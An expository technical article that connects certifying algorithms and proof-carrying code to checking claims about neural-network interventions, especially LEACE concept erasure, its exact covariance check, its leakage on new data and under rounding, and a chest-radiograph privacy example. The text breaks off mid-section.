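# When an Intervention on a Neural Network Can Certify Its Own Success

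## Certifying algorithms, proof-carrying code and interventions on networks

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using learned numbers called weights. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input. An intervention is a change to the weights, or to the numbers the layers compute (the activations), meant to produce a stated effect. For example, an engineer might intervene to stop a hiring model from using gender, or to correct a fact that a language model gets wrong.

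Software that intervenes on a neural network usually finishes by printing a score. Suppose a company runs such a tool on a network that ranks job applications, and the tool prints "concept removed, probe at chance". The concept is a labelled property of the inputs, here the applicant's gender. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict the concept from the network's representation alone, and a probe at chance does no better than always guessing the most common answer. The company did not write the tool and employs nobody who could audit it, so it needs to know what it can conclude from this output.

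A network can still encode information that an adversary failed to detect during training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. During training, an adversary (a small classifier) learned to predict race from the network's representation, while the network was adjusted to make those predictions fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the finished network's representations of the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. Chance variation on a test set of 10,000 tweets is about half a percentage point, too small to explain this result. On another 166,000 tweets that the adversarial training had never used,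 the figure was 59.7%.

The 49.0% was a correct measurement of the adversary, the one classifier that the network had been trained for fifty epochs to defeat. A success score is a self-report if it comes from the tool itself, or from the data and measure that the tool optimised. This one was misleading about what a reader would care about, whether anyone can still find race in the network.

Self-reports will matter more if people who cannot inspect a network start requesting changes to it. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes an AI agent that would take a correction from, say, a family doctor, pick a suitable intervention and change the model permanently. It would then report what it changed, whether the change generalises and what side effects it had. The doctor could use the agent without understanding the network, but would need some reason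 to believe its report.

### What the tools do to a network

Concept erasure changes a network's representations or weights so that nobody can read a concept from the network, or so that the network can no longer produce it. A crude eraser for gender finds the direction along which the representations of men and women differ and removes every representation's component along it. More elaborate erasers work in rounds. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a probe, shifts every representation in the direction that makes the probe less able to detect the concept, and trains a new probe from scratch every eight rounds, because a new probe can detect traces that the old one missed.

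To find out what a component does, researchers can ablate it: they replace its output with zero, an average, or its output on another input, and see what changes. Activation patching is a related method. As *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes it, the researcher runs the network on a corrupted prompt, inserts one component's activation from a run on the clean prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. The score depends on choices that researchers rarely state alongside their main result. For example, measuring recovery in probabilities instead of logits (the raw scores from which a network computes probabilities) can reverse the ranking of the components.

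The best-known weight-editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, change a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Steering adds a vector to the activations during a run and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Certifying algorithms

Programmers faced the problem of unsupported answers long before anyone edited a language model. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes an example from LEDA, a popular library of graph algorithms, which gained a planarity test in 1991. (A graph is a set of points, or vertices, with edges joining some of them. It is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing.) The test used an algorithm with a sound proof of correctness. But in 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings.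 It took them some days to find the bug. Users had been willing to accept the answer "non-planar" without evidence, partly because everybody knew the algorithm was correct.

Mehlhorn and Näher adopted certifying algorithms as the remedy for the library. A certifying algorithm returns an answer and a witness, which is extra data that lets a simple program, the checker, confirm that particular answer. A certificate consists of a precise claim and the witness offered for it.

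Two-colouring is the standard example. The task is to decide whether each vertex of a graph can be painted red or green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no. A certifying program also outputs a witness for its answer. If the answer is yes, the witness is the colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every edge have different colours. If the answer is no, the witness is an odd cycle, a closed route along an odd number of edges, the smallest being a triangle. Colours must alternate along any route, so if a route started at a red vertex and returned to it after an odd number of steps, that vertex would also have to be green. The checker confirms that the edges exist in the graph, that the route closes and that the number of edges is odd.

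Finding the witness takes hardly more work than finding the answer. The program colours some vertex red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red, and so on, and records which neighbour gave each vertex its colour. If both ends of an edge have the same colour, the program follows these records from each end back to the starting vertex. The two trails are either both even in length or both odd, so together with the edge they form a closed route of odd length.

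The program's author relies on the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The user only needs to see that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring, which takes a minute. For harder problems, the two directions differ much more in difficulty. It is difficult to prove that every non-planar graph contains a certain kind of subgraph, but the proof that such a subgraph makes a graph non-planar fits in a paragraph.

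In general, write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $w$ for the witness. The witness property is the following implication:

*If $x$ is a valid input and the checker accepts $(x, y, w)$, then $y$ is a correct output for $x$.*

McConnell and colleagues also require that checking a triple be trivial and that the implication have a simple proof. They deliberately leave both requirements informal.

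The implication holds for every triple, however it was produced, so the program that computed $y$ can have bugs, run on a stranger's server or remain a trade secret. An attacker may even have tampered with it. If $y$ is wrong for a valid input, no witness exists that the checker would accept. However, an accepted witness shows only that the answer is right for this one input and leaves open how the program behaves on the next.

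The condition that $x$ be valid is easy to overlook. Suppose a program searches a supposedly sorted list for the number 7 and reports that it is absent, giving two neighbouring entries, 5 and 9, as the witness. These entries prove that 7 is absent only if the list is in fact sorted. Otherwise 7 may be elsewhere in the list, and a checker that reads only two entries won't detect it. Certificates for networks often rely on similar unchecked assumptions, such as that the labels are right or that tomorrow's inputs will resemble today's.

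Two approaches fail McConnell and colleagues' requirements for a witness, and both have counterparts among tools for neural networks. In the first, a program supplies a full log of its run. The log is easy to check, but it only shows what the program did. To conclude that the answer is right, the user still needs a proof that the program is correct, which is what was missing in the first place. A training curve on which the adversary's accuracy falls to 50% is this kind of log. In the second, the checker ignores the witness and solves the whole problem again, which is roughly what an auditor does by training new probes on an "erased" representation. This can be well worth doing, but the auditor then has to rely on the quality of their own search.

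Certifying algorithms grew partly out of the theory of program checking that Blum and Kannan started in 1989. Their checker receives no witness. It tests an ordinary program's answer on one input by calling the same program on other inputs, with some randomness. It very probably accepts if the program is correct on every input, and very probably rejects if the answer being tested is wrong. McConnell and colleagues object that the theory assumes the checker is free of errors, even though it may be an arbitrarily complicated program as long as it runs in polynomial time.

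### What still needs trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to be true. A certifying algorithm reduces the trusted base but doesn't eliminate it, since the checker must still be correct. LEDA's program for maximum matchings, a much harder problem than two-colouring, has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. Its planarity program has 900 lines, and the checker has 130. In *Certifying Algorithms*, a lecture with the same title as the survey, Mehlhorn discusses who checks the checker. Until 2011 he answered that checkers are simple enough to trust. Then he and his collaborators began to verify them formally with a proof assistant, and one of LEDA's checkers turned out to be incomplete.

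The checker also needs the original input. McConnell and colleagues warn that a checker for a sorting program must confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input. If it checked only the order, a program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input would pass. Similarly, a tool that replaced every representation with zeros would drive every probe to chance, but it would also destroy all the other information in the representations. A claim of erasure should therefore also cover what survives. Avitan and colleagues measure this by testing whether probes for other concepts, such as a person's profession, do as well after the edit as before.

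For a network, the trusted base usually includes the labelled data and the written specification of what "removed" means. It can also include arithmetic. The certificates in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the chips that run networks round their results.

### Proof-carrying code

A checker can confirm only the claim it is given, so it matters who writes that claim. Proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique for running programs from untrusted sources, clearly specifies who does. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered an operating system whose users want to load their own packet filters (small programs that sort network traffic) into the kernel, the core of the system, where a faulty program can do great damage.

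The host, the party that will run the code, first writes and publishes a safety policy. The policy described in Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* has two parts. The rules list the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe. The interface specifies what the host guarantees when it calls the foreign program and what the program must guarantee when it returns.

The producer then writes the program and mechanically computes its verification condition from the program's instructions and the policy. This condition is a logical formula that, if true, implies that the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula, using any method and as much effort as needed, and ships the proof with the code.

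The host computes the verification condition from the code it received, rather than trusting the producer's formula, and checks that the attached proof proves it. If it does, the host can run the program any number of times without further checks. This one-time validation took 1 to 3 milliseconds for Necula and Lee's packet filters. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the host will nearly always reject the package, and any altered package that passes still contains safe code.

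Necula contrasts proof-carrying code with cryptographic signatures, which establish who made a program, but even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. With proof-carrying code, the host has to trust only its proof checker and the soundness of its policy.

The proof guarantees only what the policy requires. Necula's worked example is a short routine in hand-optimised machine code that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires that the routine read only valid memory addresses and that, given a list of the right type, it return an integer. It doesn't require the integer to be the sum, so a routine that returned zero for every list would also get a certificate. This limit is reasonable for an operating system, which needs protection and can leave the arithmetic to the user who wrote the filter.

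Most tools for editing networks reverse this division of labour. The developer of an eraser chooses the probe, the dataset and the threshold below which the concept counts as gone, then reports that the eraser met the standard. In Necula's terms, the code producer has written the safety policy. This can go wrong even when the producer is honest, as Elazar and Goldberg's adversary shows. Some recent work tries to apply the older approach to networks. *BlockCert* (2025) cites proof-carrying code as a model for attaching machine-checkable certificates to blocks of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

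### "Some probe" and "no probe"

How much a witness can do depends on the logical form of the claim. Let $b$ be the accuracy of the best constant guess. The claim that information about a concept remains is existential, and the claim that it is gone is universal:

$$\exists f:\ \mathrm{acc}(f) > b \qquad\qquad \forall f:\ \mathrm{acc}(f) \le b$$

where $f$ ranges over probes.

One can show that some probe recovers the concept by presenting that probe. The checker runs it on held-out data, which were not used to compute or tune the intervention or the probe, and counts the correct answers. The checker doesn't need to know how the probe was found. Claims about circuits can have the same form. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, study the claim that some set of at most $k$ components carries a given variable. They test a candidate set with an interchange intervention,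 replacing the set's activations with those from a different "donor" input and recording how often the output follows the donor. One passing set is enough, but because the number of trials is finite, the certificate comes with a stated probability of error.

Even a "some" claim can be broader than its witness supports. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) reran the parts of Elazar and Goldberg's study that concerned gender and age. Their gender probe scored 53.7% on held-out tweets from the original collection, significantly above chance, but 49.3% on hotel reviews. The age probe fell from 53.5% to 50.3%, although it scored 55.1% on blogs. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had mostly picked up incidental patterns in one sample of tweets. The gender probe was therefore a good witness that gender is recoverable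 in that sample, but not that the network encodes gender. They did not re-examine race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had at least tested on fresh tweets from the same corpus.

The claim that no probe recovers the concept covers infinitely many classifiers, and a failed probe rules out only one. More failed probes add limited support. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its erased representations with three further kinds of probe, because one kind may miss what another finds. The strongest kind varied by dataset. On a dataset of tweets, where a constant guess is right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer neural network recovered the concept 52.9% of the time and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. On a second dataset, the nearest-neighbour classifier did worst of the three.

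The gap between kinds of probe can be far larger. LEACE is an eraser aimed at linear probes, which only weight and add the numbers in a representation. After applying it, Avitan and colleagues trained a new nonlinear probe, which scored about 18 points above the constant guess, averaged over language models and concepts. After their own best method, the same kind of probe scores roughly the same as the constant guess in most settings. They still describe their scores as measurements under a fixed protocol rather than guarantees, which seems right.

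The answer "no two-colouring exists" is also a universal claim. A graph with 100 vertices has $2^{100}$ possible colourings, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try. An odd cycle of at most 99 edges rules them all out, because a small theorem connects this one checkable object to the whole space of candidates. Where such a theorem exists, a universal claim can have a short witness. For linear probes, the theorem is that if the covariance between representation and concept is exactly zero, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the usual training losses.

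Nobody has such a theorem for nonlinear probes in general, and one need not exist. With three colours instead of two, a graph colouring is still easy to check, but there is no longer a known short witness for every graph that cannot be coloured. McConnell and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no problem with short, quickly checkable witnesses for both answers belongs to a restricted class, NP ∩ coNP. Three-colouring is among the hardest problems in NP, so finding such witnesses for its "no" answers would prove that NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. McConnell and colleagues add that certification can extend beyond this class if the user accepts longer witnesses or slower checks.

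Without a theorem, a tool's developer can still make a narrower claim, such as "No probe in this list, trained by this recipe on these examples, exceeded 53%." This claim covers a finite set of probes, so anyone with the data can check it by rerunning them. It does not justify writing "concept removed" in the summary.

### Questions for a success report

A reader can largely assess any report that an intervention succeeded by asking what exactly is claimed, what the witness is, who checks it, and whether the check could have failed.

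The company's message combines two claims in one phrase. "Probe at chance" is about one classifier, while "concept removed" is about all classifiers, and neither covers any other damage the edit caused. The message also provides no witness. To make the measurement repeatable, the company would need to provide at least the edited network, the probe and the held-out examples. The claim about all classifiers would also need a theorem.

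Expert attention is no substitute for a checker. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. Both looked credible, and only a third paper showed that each was partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable. A check that an outsider could run with little effort, and that ended in a definite accept or reject, would have relied less on anyone's judgement.

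People most easily forget to ask whether the check could have failed. Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on null baselines, such as a random network or scrambled labels, to see whether its good results disappear. For erasure, the natural baseline is the network before the edit. If a probe cannot find the concept there either, its failure after the edit is no evidence that the edit worked. For example, Barrett and colleagues trained a gender probe on a version of the network that had never undergone adversarial training, and it scored 50.4% on hotel reviews. An eraser that did nothing would therefore have passed a test with that probe on those reviews.

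## Linear concept erasure and its exact check

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the clearest case of a claim about every probe that a short calculation can check. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived a single formula that takes representations with their concept labels and returns a function that edits any representation. After the edit, no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess on the fitting data, meaning the examples given to the formula. Anyone can confirm this for a given dataset by computing a few averages.

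### What linear guardedness means

Let $X$ be the representation of a randomly drawn example and $Z$ its concept label. A linear predictor computes the scores $AX + b$, one per class, where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are its learned weights. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the scores fit the true label. The representation linearly guards the concept if, for every convex loss, the best linear predictor does no better than the best constant guess:

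$$\inf_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,[L(AX+b,\ Z)] \;=\; \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\,[L(b,\ Z)]$$

Here "inf" is the lowest value that any choice of weights can reach or approach. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training a linear probe, are convex.

Linear guardedness is slightly weaker than the claim that every linear probe has chance accuracy, because accuracy only counts mistakes and is not a convex loss. Suppose each representation is a single number, with the values −1, −1 and 2 in class 0 and 1, 1 and −2 in class 1. The rule "above zero means class 1" gets four of the six right, where a constant guess gets three. Yet a linear predictor that minimises squared error or cross-entropy on these points gives the number zero weight, because the two outlying points cancel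 the other four and both classes have mean zero. Sharma and Khattar (2026) make the same point about LEACE in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, noting that the method's formal guarantee concerns convex loss, not accuracy after a threshold.

Nobody can check this definition directly, but Belrose and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to either of two much simpler conditions:

- Every class has the same mean representation, so $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for each class $j$.
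- The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero. Its entries are the covariances between each number $X_i$ in the representation and each class indicator $Z_j$, which is 1 for examples in class $j$ and 0 for all others.

These two conditions are the same fact in different notation, since

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = \Pr(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

Every class has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the means agree.

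### Why equal means defeat every linear probe

The proof needs only Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average. Take any linear predictor and any convex loss, and consider the examples of class $j$. If all classes have the same mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(AX+b,\ j) \mid Z=j] \;\ge\; L\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j]+b,\ j\big) \;=\; L\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[X]+b,\ j\big).$$

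The first step uses Jensen's inequality and the fact that a linear predictor's average score equals its score on the average input. The second step uses the equal class means. The right-hand side is the loss from guessing the constant vector $A\,\mathbb{E}[X]+b$ for every class. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor's loss is at least as high as the loss of this constant guess, and therefore at least as high as the loss of the best constant guess. The argument does not depend on the choice of $A$, $b$ or $L$. It does not cover nonlinear probes, because a nonlinear probe's average score need not equal its score on the average input.

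A user whose data have equal class means only needs to know that equal means imply linear guarding. The tool's author also needs the converse, that linearly guarded data always have equal class means, just as the author of a two-colouring program relies on the theorem that every graph that can't be two-coloured contains an odd cycle. For two classes, the converse follows from the gradient of a logistic-regression probe's cross-entropy loss. When the probe makes the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero, the gradient with respect to the weights is exactly $-\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $Z$ is the indicator of class 1. If the class means differ, this covariance is not zero, and a small step along it lowers the loss. Some linear probe therefore beats the constant guess, so the data are not linearly guarded.

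### From the condition to an eraser

LEACE edits representations with an affine function, $r(x) = Px + b$, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. The constant has no effect on covariances, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ},$$

and the edited representation linearly guards the concept if and only if $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. With two classes, every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is a multiple of the difference between the class means, so $P$ only has to flatten that one direction.

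Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything else too. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the eraser that moves the representations as little as possible on average, in squared distance. The answer is

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

$W$ is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that all directions have variance 1 and no two are correlated. $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which contains the whitened directions that correlate with the concept. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The formula centres a representation, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original representation.

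An example from the LEACE paper shows why whitening helps. Let the first coordinate be $a$, which is 1 or −1 at random, and the second $a + z$, where $z$ is the concept, also 1 or −1 at random and independent of $a$. Setting the second coordinate to zero erases the concept and moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with $a$, the best guess of its value from the first coordinate, which carries no information about the concept. This also erases the concept, but the mean squared distance is only 1.

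On real networks, LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than earlier methods. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, a concept with 18 values, from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP, an earlier method that repeatedly trains a probe and projects out the direction it found, removed 360 in 20 rounds. Even after INLP, a probe still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. When they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

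The condition $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ applies to any affine eraser. Belrose and colleagues used it to show that three older methods also achieve linear guardedness with suitable settings, which the inventors of those methods had not been able to prove. When they applied LEACE throughout some networks, the representations at certain layers grew without limit. They fixed this by mixing LEACE's matrix with that of one of the older methods. Both matrices send $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero, so any mixture of them does too, and the guarantee holds without a new proof. *MidSteer* (2026), which develops affine edits for steering generative models, also defines its edits as the smallest change that meets a constraint on the cross-covariance.

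### Four points, before and after

Take a representation of two numbers and four labelled examples, with class 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and class 1 at (2, 0) and (2, 2). The class means are (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the overall mean is (1, 1). Let $Z$ be 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0, so its average is ½. The covariance of each coordinate with $Z$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

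$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, Z) = \tfrac{0+0+2+2}{4} - 1\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X_2, Z) = \tfrac{0+0+0+2}{4} - 1\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.$$

The first covariance is not zero, so these data fail the check for guarding the concept. This result is correct, because the first coordinate reveals the class.

Both coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so whitening changes nothing here. The direction to remove is the first axis, and the LEACE formula becomes

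$$r(x_1, x_2) = (x_1, x_2) - (x_1 - 1,\ 0) = (1,\ x_2).$$

After the edit, both classes consist of the points (1, 0) and (1, 2), so both class means are (1, 1). The first coordinate is now constant, so its covariance with $Z$ is zero. The second coordinate's covariance with $Z$ is still ½ − ½ = 0, and the edit passes the check.

In this small example the two classes have become identical, so no probe can separate them. In general, LEACE guarantees only that the classes have equal means. They can still differ in spread or shape, which a nonlinear probe can use to tell them apart.

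### What the check costs

The witness is the erased representations with their labels. The checker averages the vectors in each class and compares the averages. For 2,000 examples of 512 numbers each, this takes about a million additions in a single pass, and the checker stores only one running total per class. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the computation needed to fit a close variant of LEACE grows with $nd^2 + d^3$ for $n$ examples of $d$ numbers. For the same data, that expression is about 660 million, several hundred times the number of additions in the check.

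The checker doesn't need the network, the eraser's code or the original representations. It trains no probes, so its result doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for one that recovers the concept. Readers have to trust only the labels, the arithmetic and the short proof above. Measuring what else the edit damaged does require the original representations.

### Chance by construction

The certificate covers only the data used to fit the erasure, but a company that screens job applicants mostly cares about future applicants. The usual evidence of success, a linear probe that performs at chance, can hide this difference.

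Consider what happens when someone trains a logistic-regression probe on the same examples that LEACE was fitted on. With the weights at zero, the gradient is minus the cross-covariance, which LEACE has just set to zero. The loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is already the best the probe can do. The probe keeps its zero weights and gives every example the same score. He and colleagues observed this in every one of the 1,700 combinations of concept, data split and network in their tests on face photographs: the probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

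Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, call such a score "only an algebraic sanity check". It can reveal a bug in the eraser's code. The usage example on PyPI's *concept erasure* page, for the LEACE software package, runs this kind of check. It generates 2,048 points, fits the eraser, trains a logistic regression on the erased points and confirms that no weight exceeds 0.0001. This doesn't test whether the concept is gone from other data, though a reader could easily think it does.

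Linear information about the class can reappear in new data, as a variation on the four-point example shows. Suppose the new class 0 examples are at (0, 0) and (0, 2), as before, but the new class 1 examples are at (2, 1) and (2, 3). The fitted eraser again sets the first coordinate to 1. The class means are now (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a threshold of 0.5 on the second coordinate classifies three of the four examples correctly. The eraser leaves the second coordinate unchanged because it carried no linear information about the class in the first sample.

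With many dimensions, this happens even when the old and new examples come from the same source. In an idealised case with 512 dimensions and 1,000 fitting examples per class, each class is a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and the true class means are 3 apart. Before erasure, the best linear reader is right 93% of the time.

The eraser doesn't know the true gap between the means and has to estimate it from the sample. Each coordinate of the estimate has an error with variance 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 1/500, which is tiny. But 511 of the 512 coordinates are at right angles to the true gap, and together their errors have a length of about $\sqrt{511/500} \approx 1.01$. The estimated gap therefore points about 19 degrees away from the true one. Projecting out the estimated direction leaves the part of the true gap at right angles to it:

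$$3 \cdot \frac{1.01}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1.01^2}} \approx 0.96.$$

On the fitting data the gap is exactly zero, while on new data it is 0.96. The best linear reader can use this to reach an accuracy of $\Phi(0.96/2) \approx 68\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. More fitting data reduces the leak, but slowly:

| Fitting examples per class | Gap left on new data | Best linear accuracy on new data |
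|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.19 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 52% |

He and colleagues derive the general version of this estimate. If the true gap is large compared with the estimation error, the remaining squared gap is about $(d-1)/(n\,p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of examples with the concept. This doesn't depend on the size of the original gap, so a strong concept and a moderately strong one leave about the same gap after erasure. They treat the resulting accuracy as a rough upper limit, because a real attacker also has to estimate the leftover direction from a finite sample.

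Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. In experiments by He and colleagues, linear attackers reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new face photographs, depending on the network. The erasers were fitted to roughly 93,000 images, each represented by 768 numbers. For those sizes and a concept present in a fifth of the images, the formula gives an AUROC limit of about 0.56.

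Sharma and Khattar tested LEACE on pairs of image classes, such as cats and dogs, using 512 features from the image classifier ResNet-18. After erasure, a linear probe reached 58.5% to 59.8% accuracy on held-out images. If they fitted these erasers on 4,000 images, as in their main experiments, the idealised limit is about 64%. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which does not cover new data.

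### How to test on new data

The probe must be both trained and tested on examples that the eraser never saw. A linear probe that learned zero weights on the eraser's fitting data will score at chance on any test set, however much of the concept remains there. Jin and colleagues therefore divide their data into three parts with no source video in common. They fit the eraser on one part, train a new attacker on another and evaluate the attacker once on the last.

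Training a linear probe on half of the fitting data and testing it on the other half doesn't work either. LEACE makes the class means equal over the whole fitting set, so if each class is split evenly between the halves, a small gap between the class means in one half comes with the opposite gap in the other. A probe that learns the gap in one half will tend to rank the examples in the other half backwards, and so score below chance. An auditor might mistake this for unusually thorough erasure.

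The exact check sometimes covers all the data that matter. For example, a hospital that publishes a fixed collection of image representations can fit the eraser on the whole collection before release, which He and colleagues tried in a follow-up analysis. The certificate then applies to the published collection. If a network will keep processing new inputs, the user also has to run a held-out test, which supports only a statistical claim about the probes it used.

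### Rounding error

The check tests whether two averages are equal, but computers round their results. Sharma and Khattar found a case in which even a gap in the seventh decimal place mattered.

They fitted LEACE in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, and tried to read the erased concept with two kinds of linear probe. A probe trained by gradient descent scored about 0.51, as if the erasure had fully succeeded. A closed-form probe, which finds its weights by solving a system of equations, scored between 0.83 and 0.96 on the same features. When they repeated both the LEACE fit and the closed-form solution in double precision (about sixteen digits), the closed-form probe's score fell to about 0.508.

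Suppose that, in the four-point example, rounding leaves a ten-millionth of the first coordinate's original variation, so that class 0 ends up at $1 - 10^{-7}$ and class 1 at $1 + 10^{-7}$. A linear reader can recover the original signal by subtracting 1 and multiplying the result by ten million. A closed-form solver can compute such a large weight directly. Gradient descent starts with small weights and changes each in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is almost zero here, so it would practically never reach a weight that large.

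Coarser arithmetic did not make the leak worse. In three formats that keep fewer digits than single precision, the closed-form probe again scored about 0.508. Sharma and Khattar's explanation is that single precision leaves a small residue that is consistent across examples, while the coarser formats scramble it. They changed the precision of the fit and the probe together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

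A checker that compares class means with a fixed tolerance would miss this leak. In the four-point example the gap is $2\times10^{-7}$, and most programmers would accept that as zero. A better check compares the gap with the spread of the data in the same direction. For two classes, one can compute the share of the label's variance that the best linear predictor explains:

$$R^2 = \frac{\Sigma_{XZ}^{\top}\,\Sigma_{XX}^{+}\,\Sigma_{XZ}}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

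where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the representation and $\Sigma_{XX}^{+}$ its pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse where a true one doesn't exist. For the four original points, $R^2$ is 1. If rounding shrinks the first coordinate's variation by a factor of ten million, the numerator of the covariance and the spread shrink together and $R^2$ is still 1. It drops to zero only if the variation disappears entirely.

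This safer check requires the full covariance matrix, so it takes about as much computation as fitting the eraser. It must also run in high precision to distinguish a tiny variation from none, but it is still a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat. Sharma and Khattar recommend nearly the same approach: fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with a closed-form probe.

### Edits at other layers

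A LEACE certificate applies to only one layer of one network. An edit at that layer changes the representations at every later layer, so an eraser fitted on a later layer of the unedited network may no longer fit. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer's representations from the erased ones, and then fit the next eraser. As Sharma and Khattar stress, linear guardedness is a guarantee about the current representation, so it may not hold if someone changes earlier layers after the model is released.

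## Chest radiographs and a true certificate for the wrong claim

An exact check is useful only if it tests the property its user needs. He and colleagues study a hospital that wants to share embeddings (stored representations) of chest radiographs so that other sites can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital doesn't want to reveal which patients have a chest tube, which would show that they had invasive treatment. But patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube, so the diagnosis itself is a strong hint that a tube is present. The likely attacker is a participating site. It knows which of its own patients had tubes and can use that information to train a classifier that detects tubes in other sites' patients.

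### What the diagnosis already reveals

The attacker can guess the tube from the diagnosis alone, which is called imputation. Any further information the embedding gives about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis is conditional leakage. The distinction goes back to *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022), which found that several published attacks on trained models guessed private attributes no better than imputation did.

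No eraser can prevent imputation if the recipient is supposed to learn the diagnosis. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) use "fundamental leakage" for what a task's label itself reveals about an attribute. They also prove that, when labels are somewhat uncertain, every useful representation leaks more about some attribute than the label does. The work by He and colleagues aims only to hide one named attribute.

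Let $\pi_1$ be the share of tube patients who have a pneumothorax, $\pi_0$ the share among patients without a tube, and $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$. Suppose an attacker ranks patients by diagnosis alone. A random tube patient ranks above a random patient without a tube if only the tube patient has a pneumothorax, and ties count half. The AUROC is therefore

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_0) + \tfrac12\big[\pi_1\pi_0 + (1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_0)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}.$$

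If $\beta$ is negative, the attacker reverses the ranking, so the ceiling for imputation is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{|\beta|}{2}$.

He and colleagues used CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. A tube appears in 1,423 images, and 1,253 of these also show a pneumothorax, so $\pi_1 \approx 0.88$. Of the 17,814 images without a tube, 1,943 show a pneumothorax, so $\pi_0 \approx 0.11$. This gives $\beta \approx 0.77$ and a ceiling of 0.886. Anyone who knows the diagnoses can reach that figure without the embeddings.

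### A good release that fails the check

LEACE, the linear eraser from the previous section, gives patients with and without a tube the same mean embedding over the whole population, a property called global linear guardedness. The hospital instead needs the two means to be equal among patients with a pneumothorax and, separately, among patients without one. An example with ten imaginary patients shows that the two requirements conflict.

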